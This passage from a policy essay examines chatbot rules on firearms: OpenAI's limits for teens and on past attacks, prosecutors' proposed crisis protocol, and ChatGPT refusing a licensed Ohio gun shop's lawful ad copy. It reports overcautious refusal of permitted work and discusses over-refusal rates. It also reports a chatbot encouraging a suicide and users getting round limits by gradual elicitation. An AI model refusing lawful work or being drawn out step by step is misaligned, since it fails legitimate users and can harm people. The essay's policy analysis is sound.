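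These rules apply whatever the user intends. Intent matters in the model guidelines, as in the constitution's example of the man who threatens his sister. The instruction about weapons in Claude's system prompt sets the clearest limit on a kind of detail, whatever reason the user gives. A customer who read only the usage policies would therefore expect a flat refusal, while one who read the guidelines would often expect the chatbot to use its judgement.

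### A limit that applies without signs of intent

OpenAI moved partway towards flat limits on 30 October 2026, when it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that people could misuse for violence, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Chen reports that teenagers can still ask ChatGPT how to prevent or calm violence and where to find support.

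OpenAI also announced a narrower limit for all users. ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past mass attack, including by describing which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. OpenAI says these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", even to details available elsewhere online (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). People can still ask how an attack affected the victims and what the warning signs were.

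A limit of this kind removes much of what makes gradual elicitation work. A teenager who chats pleasantly for an hour and then says he is writing a novel should get the same answer, because the answer never depended on his reasons. OpenAI had already tried this on other subjects. According to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, the company's December 2025 rules for users aged 13 to 17 barred violent role play, among other things, even if the user presented the request as fictional, historical or educational. A flat limit also covers people who hide their intentions, as many mass shooters do, according to Mother Jones.

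But the model must still decide in each reply what counts as practical information about weapons. A question that would fit into a physics lesson may also come from someone trying to make a gun, and the model can't tell which from the question alone. If it applies the limit only to explicit questions about weapons, a patient user can avoid the limit by asking a series of less explicit ones.

The limit for teenagers also depends on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described a plan to automatically move anyone identified as under 18 into a restricted version of ChatGPT. The system now estimates age from signals such as behaviour, and keeps checking. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

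Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users are under 18, and that the system spots 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Out of 1,000 users, 90 minors and 45 adults would get the restricted version, so a third of those restricted would be adults, and 10 minors would get the unrestricted version. An adult gun owner could have the restrictions removed by showing identification, though some would rather not identify themselves to a technology company before asking about guns.

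Age is also only a rough guide to who is dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 when she attacked, so a limit for minors would have applied to at most part of the eight months she spent talking to ChatGPT about guns.

Teenagers who hunt or shoot competitively with their families will lose some answers that they could have used safely. OpenAI has argued against keeping young people away from chatbots. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. The limit on past attacks also affects adults, and a criminologist who studies how attackers get their weapons may now learn more from a newspaper archive than from ChatGPT.

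OpenAI has probably made the right trade-off for teenagers, because few of them urgently need practical information about weapons from a chatbot and they can still ask a parent or an instructor. It is less clear whether the limits work. Earlier in October, according to Reuters, Common Sense Media had reported that the teen version often alerted parents late, or not at all, when their children talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027 and to update it every six months. It would be most useful if it included how many conversations OpenAI's systems flagged by mistake.

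### What the prosecutors asked for

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, to request five safeguards. The signers included all five New York City district attorneys and the top prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, describes the safeguards.

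The prosecutors want chatbots to withhold information that could contribute to gun violence, such as how to modify a gun illegally, buy one without a background check or build an untraceable one. They want people to review high-risk conversations about guns, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also want each company to publish its rules on guns in one place and audit them for as long as the service runs.

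Their most original demand is a crisis protocol. If a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch into a protective mode, in effect a lasting refusal, that the user cannot undo by reframing the conversation or calling it role play.

The prosecutors cite three cases. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot, and a 23-year-old man in Texas killed himself after ChatGPT encouraged him. The third case is the shooting in British Columbia. A protocol that lasts makes particular sense in cases like the two suicides, because someone who has admitted to suicidal thoughts may take it back a minute later out of embarrassment, and a chatbot shouldn't treat this as permission to discuss guns again. The chatbot should probably keep talking to them about everything else, though, because cutting them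 off could also do harm.

The protocol would catch some honest people. Suppose that one in 200 harmless conversations about guns contains something that looks like violent or suicidal intent, perhaps a scene from a thriller or a bad joke. Out of 10,000 such conversations, the chatbot would stop discussing guns with about 50 people, and nothing they said could lift the restriction. But the prosecutors also want human review, and a reviewer could lift it. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews would take a little over eight hours. A novelist might wait a day for help with a scene, which is annoying but tolerable.

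A company that adopted the protocol would also have to decide how long it lasts and whether it carries over to a new chat. If it lasted for months, a gun owner could lose much more than one scene because of a single misread joke.

Gradual elicitation mostly avoids the protocol, because polite technical questions that never hint at violence will not trigger it. Of the prosecutors' demands, only the one that chatbots withhold the information protects against this approach in the conversation itself. That demand also covers gun-making that is legal in many states, though the prosecutors could fairly reply that a chatbot often can't tell which state its user is in.

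The prosecutors also complain that OpenAI's rules don't specifically mention firearms and that the company has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user plans to harm others. The first complaint is accurate, but naming guns achieves little by itself. Meta's rules name them, and its Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful final replies in about two-fifths of the scripted conversations, on many subjects, that Ma, Liu and colleagues ran.

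Publishing the rules in one place would do more good. In June 2026, 35 members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind what policies they apply when users request information about deadly weapons (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force*, 2026). If members of Congress have to write a letter to learn the rules, an ordinary gun owner has little hope of knowing them. An earlier letter backed by 42 attorneys general asked for better safeguards on chatbots generally, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office.

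Audits would also help, but OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". This apparently bars outsiders from checking whether ChatGPT follows the company's rules on guns unless OpenAI invites them to.

### Everytown and the Ohio gun shop

Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, published recommendations for AI companies on 28 September 2026, about two months before the prosecutors' letter. Gun-rights writers describe them as an attempt to limit what people can learn. According to NewsBreak's *Everytown’s Post-Midterm Playbook Targets MSRs, AI Chatbots*, Everytown told supporters in an online briefing on 5 November that it planned to press AI companies to restrict firearm-related content as one of its next moves.

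Going by that description, Everytown and the prosecutors agree that companies should restrict some content about guns, though an opponent's summary is an unreliable source for the details of a proposal. The crisis protocol differs because it depends on what the user reveals about himself, so it would not affect a hunter who shows no sign of wanting to hurt anyone.

The day after Everytown published its recommendations, OpenAI updated its Commerce Policies, which exclude guns, ammunition and accessories from product listings in ChatGPT's shopping feature. In October, ChatGPT refused to help the Ohio gun shop with its advertising. Williams suggests these events are connected.

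Gennifer Hesseling and her husband started the shop, Hesseling & Sons in Lima, in a garage in 2017. She had used ChatGPT for more than a year to write playful posts, including a successful campaign to sell products before they arrived. When she asked for a similar campaign for gold-plated pistols, ChatGPT refused and said her dealer's licence made no difference, because the restriction covered lawful sales too. It still offered to help with branding, job advertisements, event announcements and safety education. When she asked what had changed, ChatGPT could not tell her whether the rules were new or it had been wrong to help her before.

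The evidence that Everytown caused this is weak. OpenAI would have had to rewrite a policy overnight, and the policy it updated concerns shopping listings, not social media posts. The clause against weapons "procurement" had been in the usage policies since at least October 2025. More likely, OpenAI changed how strictly its models or monitors apply an old rule, or the model became more likely to refuse. Either way, the shop has a reasonable complaint, because it relied on the service for part of its marketing and the service changed without notice or explanation.

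ChatGPT's explanations do not show why OpenAI changed a rule, since a model has no reliable knowledge of its developer's reasons. In an interview for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, ChatGPT first said it could not promote or arrange even legal gun sales. It then withdrew part of that answer as too broad, because OpenAI's published rules do not cover every routine task a dealer might need.

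A columnist for Townhall, a conservative American website, had no such trouble when he asked ChatGPT to find a suppressor for his rifle, taking price and ratings into account. It gave him specifications and recommendations, and it also explained his state's rules on transferring a gun to a relative. He still believed the Hesselings' account.

The two experiences are hard to reconcile with the written rule. Helping somebody choose a suppressor is surely closer to "procurement" than writing a post for a shop, yet ChatGPT helped the buyer and refused the seller. ChatGPT may be applying a narrower unpublished rule about promoting sales, or its behaviour may vary from one conversation to the next, as it did when the Tumbler Ridge shooter repeated a request and got a different answer.

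The shop would have faced a similar restriction on Meta's platforms, which don't allow paid advertisements that promote the sale or use of weapons, ammunition or accessories for modifying weapons. So AI companies aren't the only ones that refuse to promote guns. But declining to carry an advertisement differs from declining to help write one, because people don't expect a word processor to refuse work because of the user's trade.

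### How often chatbots refuse lawful questions

These two anecdotes are most of the public evidence on whether chatbots refuse too many lawful questions about guns. Nobody seems to have published a measurement. General tests of over-refusal are not a substitute, because a model with a low overall rate can have a higher rate on a single subject, as Sonnet 5 did with explosives.

Measuring how often chatbots refuse lawful questions about guns would not be difficult. Hunters, dealers, gunsmiths, collectors and novelists could write questions from their own experience, and testers could send each one to the main chatbots. To have an 80% chance of telling a refusal rate of 5% from one of 10%, they would need about 430 questions per chatbot. They should ask each question several times, because the answers vary, and also at the end of a long conversation, when a monitor that tracks the whole conversation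 might wrongly flag an innocent enthusiast.

The Ohio shop could provide an even simpler test. It presumably still has a year's worth of requests that ChatGPT answered, and sending them again would show how many ChatGPT now refuses. This would reveal much more about the change than asking ChatGPT to explain its behavior.

Without such figures, neither side can show how common its examples are. Gun-control campaigners point to conversations in which a chatbot helped a dangerous person, and gun owners point to refusals of harmless requests. Both happen, sometimes with the same chatbot, and a company could make either one rarer by accepting more of the other. It needs to know both rates to choose sensibly.

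### Who should decide what adults may learn

In *Gun Control Groups Want to Decide What AI Can Tell You*, Townhall columnist Knighton (2026) objects to private groups influencing what chatbots tell people about guns. Knighton wants chatbots to be as neutral as libraries and fears that companies under pressure from lawsuits and activists will shut down lawful discussion, including safety education.

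People who worry about AI and violence usually give this argument too little weight. Guns are a lawful product in the United States, and owning one is a constitutional right. A handful of companies now answer questions for more than a billion people, so a restriction they all adopt comes close to a general rule that no legislature has passed. Mistakes also affect gun owners most, and those who complain to a company may get no explanation.

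But somebody has to decide, because removing every limit would also be a decision. If OpenAI did that, the people harmed as a result would have had no more say in it than the Hesselings had in the decision that affected them. Everytown is entitled to argue for more restrictions, and the gun owners' groups for fewer. The library comparison is also limited, because a library doesn't diagnose a reader's mistakes or encourage him to continue.

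The objection is stronger when public officials make the request. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the National Rifle Association that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress views they dislike. The 21 prosecutors asked for meetings, which is far from coercion. But Florida's attorney general has already opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, so a company that gets such a letter may agree to more than it thinks wise. Publishing the resulting rules would at least let gun owners see what the companies had conceded.

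### Four ways to draw the line

The positions above suggest that a company can decide who gets an answer based on the user's age, a verified trade, the type of detail requested or signs of intent.

The age limit is the easiest measure to defend but the least useful here. It protects teenagers but does nothing about adults, who are most of the people who might make a gun illegally.

Verifying users' trades would solve the problem of gunsmiths who cannot prove who they are. Anthropic already lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and licensed gun dealers in the United States would be easier to check than most professionals because the government has already checked them. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, which is too slow for thousands of small shops. With verification, the Hesselings would have avoided their argument with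 ChatGPT, if OpenAI had been willing to treat a licence as relevant.

Verification would also help somewhat with gradual elicitation. In the earlier example, one user in 10,000 meant harm and one honest user in a hundred was an enthusiast who sent the same messages, so six suspicious messages raised the probability that a user meant harm only from 0.01% to about 1%. If nine in ten enthusiasts had verified themselves, the same six messages from an unverified user would raise it to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a ban. But hunters, collectors and novelists have no licence to show, and many gun owners would dislike a company keeping a record of their names and their questions about guns. A dangerous person could also borrow a verified account.

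A limit on specific types of detail is the hardest for users to get around through conversation, and the number of honest people it turns away depends almost entirely on how much it covers. Suppose 10,000 adults ask a chatbot about guns and one of them means harm. A limit on all practical information might turn away 6,000 honest people, while a limit on complete instructions for making an untraceable gun might turn away 20, mostly hobbyists in places where making one is legal. These numbers are guesses, but the second limit clearly turns away far fewer honest people, and it still applies to a harmful user who has never revealed anything about himself.

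He can, however, collect everything that falls just short of the narrow limit, unless the company judges all the answers in the conversation together.

Acting on signs of intent places little burden on honest users when the company requires a clear sign, as the prosecutors' protocol seems to. In the example above, if the harmful user gave himself away half the time and the system noticed 80% of the signs, it would stop him 40% of the time. That is too low for a safeguard working alone, but it would be a useful addition to another one, particularly because it catches people who ask about choosing or using a gun, whom a limit on instructions for making one would miss.

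For adults, the most reasonable combination is probably a narrow limit on help with making untraceable guns, which no explanation from the user can lift, and a crisis protocol that only a human reviewer can end. Licensed gunsmiths could apply for more access. Chatbots could still discuss everything else about guns, including the Hesselings' gold-plated pistols. The companies would need to draft the list of forbidden details carefully, and should ask both gunsmiths and prosecutors to read it before publishing it.
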